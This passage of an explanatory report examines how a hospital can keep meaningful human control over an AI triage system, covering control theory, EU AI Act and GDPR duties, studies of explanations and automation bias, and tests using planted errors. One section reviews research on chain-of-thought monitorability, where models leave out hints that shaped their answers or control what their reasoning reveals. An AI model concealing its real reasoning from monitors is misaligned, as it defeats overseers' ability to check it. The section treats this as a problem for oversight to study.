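Explanations also take time that staff could spend on patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues only until they gain experience. They say society demands an explanation when a decision affects somebody else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. The hospital can follow the same rule by giving the nurse a one-line explanation by default and keeping the full one for cases that somebody questions.

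### Seeing and steering

An explanation lets people see what a system is doing, and an override lets them steer it. Control theory, the mathematics of governing machines, treats these as separate properties called observability and controllability. Controllability in this sense is narrower than in the ISO/IEC definition, since it means only that inputs can bring a machine into any chosen state.

Suppose a machine contains two numbers, a setting and an error. At each step the setting stays the same unless the operator adds to it, while the error doubles:

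new setting = 1 × old setting + operator's input

new error = 2 × old error

Engineers write the two multipliers as a matrix, A = diag(1, 2), with zeros off the diagonal because the setting and the error don't affect each other. The input reaches only the setting, so the operator can't change the error. An error of 1 grows to 1,024 in ten steps. If the only sensor is also on the setting, the operator won't notice, because the readings are the same whatever the error is.

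Rudolf Kálmán developed general tests for both properties around 1960. The test for steering starts with a list of the changes an input causes, first at once and then at each later step through the machine's own workings, until the list has as many entries as the machine has internal numbers. The rank is the number of entries that can't be produced by scaling and adding earlier ones. The operator can steer the whole machine only if the rank equals the number of internal numbers. Here the input changes only the setting, so B = (1, 0), and its effect one step later, AB, is also (1, 0). The rank is 1 but the machine has two internal numbers, so it fails. The test for seeing applies the same method to the sensor's successive readings. For a sensor on the setting, C = (1, 0) and CA is also (1, 0), so the rank is again 1 and the machine fails this test too.

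If the sensor instead shows the sum of the two numbers, the operator can work out both. Suppose the operator does nothing and successive readings are 5 and 8. Because the error doubles at each step, an increase of 3 means that it was 3 at the first reading and the setting was 2. But the operator still can't stop the error from doubling. The problem is reversed if the sensor shows the setting again and the input adds the same amount to both numbers. Some sequence of inputs would then bring the error to zero, but the operator can't work out which one without knowing the error.

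The hospital therefore has to test separately whether the nurse can spot a bad ranking and whether the nurse can change it.

The comparison with AI is limited because Kálmán's tests require known equations and a fixed list of internal numbers, and they give a yes or no that ignores how long anything takes. Observability also does not guarantee understanding. The model's developer can read every number inside the network, which makes it completely observable in the engineer's sense, and still be unable to explain why it put a patient fourteenth. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a term closer to the hospital's needs, monitorability, which is the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

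### What the vendor must tell the hospital

Article 13 of the AI Act governs what the vendor must tell the hospital. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must give the system's accuracy in testing, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and foreseeable risks to health and safety, including those from predictable misuse. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs. When appropriate, they must give the system's performance for particular groups, such as small children.

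The article's requirements are weaker on reasons for individual results. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a vendor whose product gives no reasons may argue that it has nothing to describe. The vendor would still have to show that the hospital can interpret the rankings. In practice, the hospital has a stronger claim to information about the system's limits than to reasons for its results, and should write any explanation feature it wants into the contract.

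### What the hospital must tell the patient

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives affected people the right to demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers nearly all the uses in Annex III, including triage, but not a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

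To explain the system's role, the hospital has to know what the nurse did. If the nurse confirmed the ranking after four seconds, the hospital could not honestly describe the AI as merely advisory. The hospital must give this explanation even though the vendor knows far more about the model, so the contract should require the vendor to help by a set deadline.

It isn't certain that the right already applies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus postponed the duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date in August 2026 did not change. On that reading, patients have had the right since then. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among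 those postponed, so a hospital could argue that no system is high-risk before December 2027. The hospital would gain little by refusing a grieving family on that ground, particularly as they may have a second right under data protection law.

That second right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect given this older right. Article 86 seems more useful than that for the hospital, where a nurse reviews the ranking. The GDPR right is aimed at decisions "based solely on automated processing", a condition that Article 86 does not have.

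However, a nominal review may not keep the hospital outside the GDPR rule. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender relied heavily on it. A patient could similarly argue that the hospital's decisions are automated if the nurse reviewing them approves everything. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would have to justify automating the decisions as well as explain them, because the GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only in narrow circumstances.

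### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading case on what people must be told began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

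An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce its decision. The court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals used, along with a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

The Court of Justice took a different view of what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different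 result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the result actually used, including why it differed from the one she had seen.

The company had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law excluded access as a rule where it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that national law can't decide the outcome in advance. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

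For the hospital, the ruling is a useful guide even where the GDPR right does not apply. A statement such as "with a systolic blood pressure below 90 you would have moved from fourteenth to second" is short, and the patient can compare it with their own records. It must come from rerunning the system, because a member of staff who guesses what would have changed the ranking is describing how triage ought to work. CK's trouble began with an account that didn't match the result. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for the same practical standard under Article 86, which is that what people learn must enable them to challenge the decision.

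### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A patient can take a week to study an explanation, but the nurse has only seconds to use one to judge whether a ranking is good. Experiments suggest that explanations often don't help people make this judgement.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. The model's answers varied in whether they were correct and whether they came with an explanation or sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were not nurses, but the result is worrying for a hospital because fluent text also makes a wrong ranking more persuasive.

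Clinicians also differ in how they respond to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's prediction and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The prediction clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation was too small to rule out chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it. Ten people are too few to show who benefits, but a hospital would want to know about this variation before giving every nurse the same screen.

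The study closest to the triage case is an older one, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its prediction. The study also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The highlighting was supposed to reveal that something was wrong with these models, but they lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with it and 11.3 without it, a difference that could be chance.

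Earlier studies had similar findings. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not improve their joint performance with the AI. In the experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, which the evening peak is unlikely to reduce.

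Explanations can help when they make an AI's advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking it much easier than solving the maze. Fok and Weld (2024) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but a coloured patch on an X-ray only shows which part of the image the model's prediction came from, not whether the prediction is right.

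So the hospital should ask for explanations the nurse can check against the patient. "Complaint as entered: back pain. Blood pressure: not taken" is hardly an explanation in the engineer's sense, but a nurse who heard the patient describe a sudden tearing pain can see at once what information the system lacked. "High influence: age, complaint" would give the nurse nothing to check. The hospital would need a trial with the department's own nurses to find out whether the line works at peak hours.

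### A language model's written reasoning

The hospital's vendor may offer the model's written reasoning, which looks better than either line. Many general-purpose models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it can read like a colleague's notes. It is evidence about the ranking only if it reflects what caused the ranking. This is most likely when the task is too hard for the model to do without the written steps, because the model then uses the text as working memory. If the model can reach the ranking without writing anything down, the text may be a plausible account that had no effect on the result.

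Experimenters can test for this by planting a possible influence on the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to questions, picked out the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the vendor can use the method on any model. It could add "patient's brother works here" to some test records and check whether those patients move up without any mention of the brother.

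A record of a model's reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control what their reasoning revealed, even when told that someone was monitoring it, and judged such control unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

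The outlook had worsened by the end of the year. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their ability to control what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the OpenAI researchers conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests of models before release support this conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

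Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem. This is encouraging, but a hospital can't do this training itself and has to use whatever model its vendor rents.

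The hospital may not see the model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, recorded in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the original reasoning text, and that several Anthropic models omitted the text by default. A summary can leave out the cause of a ranking even when the original text includes it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, in which the first unmet condition shows where monitoring failed. If the model never wrote down the real reason, the hospital can't recover it by reading more carefully.

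An investigator can use written reasoning as a lead. If it mentions the patient's age, the investigator can rerun the case with a different age and see whether the ranking changes. The nurse should probably not see the reasoning during the shift, because it is long, persuasive and hard to check in thirty seconds.

### Choosing a model that people can read

All of this effort goes into explaining models that nobody can read directly. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that people should instead use models they can inspect, such as a short points system, a small set of rules or a sum of simple curves. Her reason is that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that inspectable models are usually less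 accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age and blood pressure.

A famous example from medicine supports her case. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network did best, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A triage system that learned this pattern would give them low priority. The team decided against the neural network because it might contain the same error and others that nobody could find. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model in which doctors could see the asthma term and remove it.

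The main reply is that patients benefit from correct results, whether or not anyone understands them. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They relied on evidence that it worked, and London would ask for the same kind of evidence for AI. Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable AI*, would not give up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer detector to make it explainable. They treat explainability as one of several means of control and would assume that no AI system is trustworthy. The other means include sanity checks, which reject results outside known bounds, and a second model trained on different data to catch implausible output from the main one.

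Ten points would be a lot to give up, but the figure is assumed, and Rudin claims the real one is often close to zero. The asthma case also shows a weakness in relying on tested performance. The neural network had the best score on past patients, but that score would not have revealed the error, because patients with asthma in the test data really did survive. Somebody would have had to think of asthma beforehand to find the error by testing.

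The hospital can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a simple points system by having the vendor run one on the same past cases. If the points system misses no more emergencies than the language model, the hospital should buy it. It may well do worse on what patients say at the desk, because unlike a language model it can't read free text. In that case, the vendor could use the language model to turn the patient's words into a few fixed entries, such as "pain: sudden, tearing", and a readable score to set the order of patients. The nurse could correct a wrong entry in a few seconds, and everyone could see why the patient's place changed.

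## Testing whether people can exercise control

A nurse can have a working override, the authority to use it and a helpful explanation on the screen, and still let wrong rankings through. The contract and the vendor's documentation can't show whether this happens, because it depends on what people do at the evening peak. The hospital has to test for this, and studies of other reviewers suggest that it should not expect a good result.

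### The argument against relying on a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a clerk sign each decision. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by someone who has the authority to override the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. Reviewers often reject accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the advice.

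He thinks training has limited benefit, because an organisation usually buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

He also objects that requiring oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe to buy and shifts the blame to the person using it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. For example, after Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

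Green would require an agency to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He doesn't want the algorithms to run without people.

One reply is that the evidence is not uniform enough to support the argument. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on mostly artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual work, with little study of what overseers do in their jobs. A volunteer judging invented cases has less to lose than a nurse, and has no patient to observe directly.

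Another reply is that an override can be worth having even if people use it badly on average. The nurse may be poor at spotting subtle errors in the ranking but still be the only one who notices that the list has frozen.

The objection about false security is much weaker once somebody has tested the oversight. Green answers that even effective review would make systems nobody should use, such as some forms of police surveillance, seem respectable. That is a fair point about surveillance, but an emergency department has to prioritise its patients somehow. The most useful part of his argument for a hospital is that whoever relies on a reviewer should have to show that the reviewer catches errors.

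### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that reviewers' behaviour can be complicated. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those in the two AI groups which kind of AI they had.

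Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared when participants used the fair AI, and when they used the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women.

They often rejected the AI's advice, though. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that participants chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant clearly higher. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The researchers call this reluctance to follow advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. It did not stop the discrimination, so a manager who looked only at how often participants disagreed with the AI would have wrongly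 thought the oversight was working well.

Overriding an AI too much or too little lowers performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

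Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern. When classifying bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

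Newer AI has not changed this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The general pattern is credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

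The hospital therefore needs results for the nurse alone, the system alone and the two together. If the system alone does best, the nurse's ordinary overrides are probably making the queue worse, and it would be better for the nurse to override the system only when he or she knows something it doesn't.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions, but even very experienced people often are. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

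General training in AI didn't protect doctors from bad advice either. NEJM Clinician reports that in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI judged six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the harm done by bad advice but not whether the doctors would have done better without AI advice.

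### Where people did better

The most encouraging evidence comes from an American child protection agency that receives more reports of suspected abuse than it can investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 cases so that the teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for only some families. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency carried out no more investigations overall.

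The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it freed them to think about things it didn't cover, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. About five people discussed each case, and each could bring up information the algorithm lacked. They had only minutes, but that is far more than thirty seconds.

The trial shows that the algorithm helped people, but it does not directly show that people caught the algorithm's errors. The agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They conclude that the teams with the score would have done better than the algorithm alone.

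Professionals can also be hard to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two equally defensible models scored every applicant, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is too small an effect to distinguish from zero. But the margin of error allows an effect of roughly one percentage point, which would mean about a quarter more admissions, because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The experiment also had no correct answers, so it could not show whether officers caught the models' mistakes or simply ignored the scores.

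A randomised trial in medicine leaves a similar doubt. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's summary of the patient with the notes of those who didn't, and found them almost indistinguishable. The doctors evidently didn't copy the chatbot, but they may have ignored it.

Individuals also differ. Judges often override algorithmic recommendations, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such recommendations, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. This is a reason to look at each nurse's results as well as the department's average, and to find out what the best nurses do.

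The successful child protection teams had their own information, colleagues to talk to and a clear idea of what the score was based on. A triage nurse also has his or her own information, from seeing the patient, but usually works alone. The hospital can't tell from studies of judges or admissions officers whether staff in its own department will be able to exercise control.

### Planting known errors

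The hospital can test this directly by putting errors into ordinary work and counting how many the nurse catches. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used this design on an AI reviewer that checked financial summaries. Each summary contained either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as two swapped digits or a number from the wrong company, and a program scored the final version against the correct answers. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but the hospital can copy three of its features: a known error rate, several kinds of error and a fixed correct answer.

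In the emergency department, the test could run like this:

1. Two senior nurses independently place a set of realistic cases and keep those on which they agree. The vendor prepares a wrong ranking for each. Some errors should be crude, such as an age of 7 instead of 70, and some plausible, such as a torn aorta entered as back pain.
2. Actors play the patients, as they do in medical training, so that no real patient waits because of a planted error. A senior nurse watches the true list and removes the actors before they delay anyone.
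3. Management tells the staff that tests will take place over the coming months, but not when. Somebody who doesn't work on the ward picks the times at random, including the last hours of the night shift.
4. The software records when the error appeared, when the nurse opened the entry and what the nurse changed.
5. The nurse hears the result soon afterwards, from someone who has no say in promotions.

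Suppose the hospital plants two errors a day for 30 days, and the senior nurses also judge 600 ordinary rankings that turn out to be correct.

| Measure | Invented result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | 42 of 60, or 70% | Shows how much protection the review gives |
| Correct rankings wrongly overridden | 30 of 600, or 5% | Shows how much harm the review does |
| Time to act | 6 of the 42 catches came too late | Lowers the useful share to 36 of 60, or 60% |
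| Decline over the shift | 25 of 30 caught in the first half, 17 of 30 in the second | Shows whether tiredness is part of the problem |

The second measure is easy to leave out and can reverse the conclusion. If the system misplaces 4 of the day's 200 patients, a nurse who catches 70% of errors corrects about three of them. If the same nurse wrongly changes 5% of the other 196 rankings, that creates about ten new errors. To avoid creating more errors than they correct, the nurse would have to change no more than 1.4% of the correct rankings. The hospital should also weigh the two kinds of mistake by the harm they do, since moving someone up unnecessarily may delay others by a few minutes, while missing a torn aorta can be fatal.

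An average can also hide which kinds of error people often miss. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny ones and only 21% of those about harmless masses. The hospital should report results separately for each kind of error and build a software limit against those that nurses rarely catch.

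The test should also include asking the nurse afterwards whether they noticed anything wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images while seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment to fit the estimate. A nurse who notices an error but doesn't correct it needs more authority or confidence, and more training in reading the screen won't help.

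### Why people miss rare errors

The rate of planted errors affects the result, because people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and the usual example is airport baggage screening.

Part of the reason is that when errors are rare, most checks find nothing wrong. Suppose something looks odd in nine out of ten wrong rankings and in one out of ten correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 rankings are wrong, the nurse sees 90 odd rankings that are wrong and 90 that are correct, so she finds an error in half of her checks. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees about 100 odd rankings, of which at most one is wrong. After a few weeks of checking odd rankings and finding no errors, most people stop checking, and the rankings they skip are nearly always correct.

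When errors are rare, the nurse also gets little practice in recognising them, and people overlook what they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

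So a better system can make its overseer worse at catching errors. For the same reason, a quick test with an error in every fifth case will overstate how well the nurse catches them, because the nurse soon learns to expect them. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases and still missed most of them; they might have done even worse with one error in a hundred. Planting two errors among 200 patients is closer to real conditions, but the hospital then needs a month to collect 60 results. Even 60 results leave a wide margin of error. If the nurse catches 42 of them, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 81%.

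### How many successes are enough

The hospital also has to decide what result would be good enough. Car safety has a numerical standard, ISO 26262, whose controllability classes, C0 to C3, depend on how many drivers could still prevent harm from a malfunction. The last column shows how many people an engineer would have to test, all succeeding, to support the figure with 95% confidence.

| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid harm | Successes needed without a failure |
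|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | No fixed figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | 29 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | None, because C3 is the worst case |

A function rated C3 is still allowed. Engineers combine the controllability class with how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises to determine how reliable the part must be. The less people can do about a malfunction, the less often it may happen. A hospital could apply the same rule to triage software by requiring the vendor to make a type of error rarer if nurses seldom catch it.

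The sample sizes follow from a short calculation. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n people succeed is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. A low p makes a perfect result unlikely. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 out of 20 people succeed, the lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%, so one person in seven might still fail. Raising the bound to 90% takes 29 successes out of 29, and raising it to 99% takes 299 out of 299. If one person fails, the test needs 46 people for 90% and 473 for 99%. The guidance in ISO 26262 nevertheless accepts 20 out of 20 as adequate for C2, and says that testing for C1 may not be feasible.

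The calculation holds only under certain assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Twenty trials with one nurse show how reliable that nurse is, and little about the others.
- The people tested are a random sample of those who will do the work, including night staff and agency nurses. Volunteers are probably keener than average.
- The errors and working conditions resemble real ones. Twenty successes on a quiet morning are poor evidence about the evening peak.
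- The hospital decides beforehand what counts as a success, including the time limit, and doesn't discard failures because the nurse "was distracted". Distraction is what it is testing.

A department with only 40 triage nurses can't test 299. It can test all 40, which shows who succeeded that time but is weak evidence about the next time, because the same nurse may catch an error on Monday and miss it on Friday. It can also test each nurse several times and have a statistician allow for the repeated trials. Judging by the studies of radiologists, most departments won't get near a perfect result anyway. The formula is mainly useful when a vendor announces that all ten nurses in a demonstration found the error, since that result supports a success rate of only about 74%.

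### Signs in the daily records

Planting errors takes effort, so the hospital can't test everybody all the time. Between tests, it can use its records to decide where to look, though every warning sign in them also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What it can mean innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | Nurses accept everything, or can't reach the override | The system is nearly always right |
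| Reviews of a few seconds | Nurses confirm without reading | The case was clear, or the nurse had already seen the patient |
| Many confirmations at the same moment | Somebody is clearing a backlog unread | A network fault delivered them together |
| Fewer overrides late in the shift | Nurses are tired | Fewer or simpler cases arrive at night |
| One nurse overrides far more than the rest | The nurse distrusts the system or favours certain patients | The nurse works the shifts with the most children |
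| Nobody ever stops the system | Staff don't know how, or fear the consequences | It has never failed badly |

To tell the two columns apart, the hospital needs an estimate of the system's error rate that doesn't come from the nurses' overrides. A senior nurse could triage a random sample of patients again without seeing the ranking. If the system turns out to misplace 2% of patients, the month's 6,000 patients include about 120 errors, and nurses who made only three overrides let nearly all of them through. If the senior nurse finds no errors in 299 cases, the same formula supports an error rate below 1%, and a month with few overrides is much less worrying.

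If management required nurses to override at least 5% of rankings, the target would be very easy to meet. A nurse who was two overrides short at the end of a shift could swap two patients with sprained ankles. Green also objects that frequent overrides do not prove quality, and that an organisation should repair or abandon an algorithm that needs so many. Some official guidance nonetheless lends support to such a target, since it treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often.

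### Getting people to catch more errors

The right remedy depends on which measure came out badly. If nurses catch fewer errors late in the shift, as in the invented results, rotation is the obvious thing to try. A fresh nurse who kept up the earlier rate would raise the total from 42 to 50. Each change requires a handover, and the incoming nurse has to get to know a full waiting room. If nurses miss the same errors in the first hour as in the last, rotation will not help.

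If the reviews are too short, giving each nurse fewer cases helps. The nurse could review half the rankings for a minute each instead of all of them for thirty seconds each, and leave the clear cases to the software, which would still need occasional spot checks. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks, although this was only an association between experiments. In triage, the system could handle the vital signs while the nurse concentrates on how the patient looks and speaks.

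The most direct way to address automation bias is to have the nurse record how urgent the patient is before the system's ranking appears, so that the ranking can't influence the nurse's judgment. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, counts this among the more promising ones. It also produces useful data, because every disagreement between the nurse and the system is worth reviewing. Doing this for all 200 patients would mean doing all triage by hand, which the hospital bought the system to avoid. Doing it for one patient in ten, at two minutes each, takes 40 minutes a day.

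Another option is to show the reviewer how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with the help of ChatGPT, whose advice was deliberately wrong in three. One group was told how accurate ChatGPT generally was and also saw a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these aids, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.4 to 13.9, but the trial can't show which aid helped. A hospital would also want to know how often the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, because a green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light.

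A general warning is easier to give but probably less effective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of people who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. These figures don't show whether people corrected the errors. Showing nurses examples of this system's mistakes should help more, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases with known wrong answers in the training. The planted errors from the last test would be good examples.

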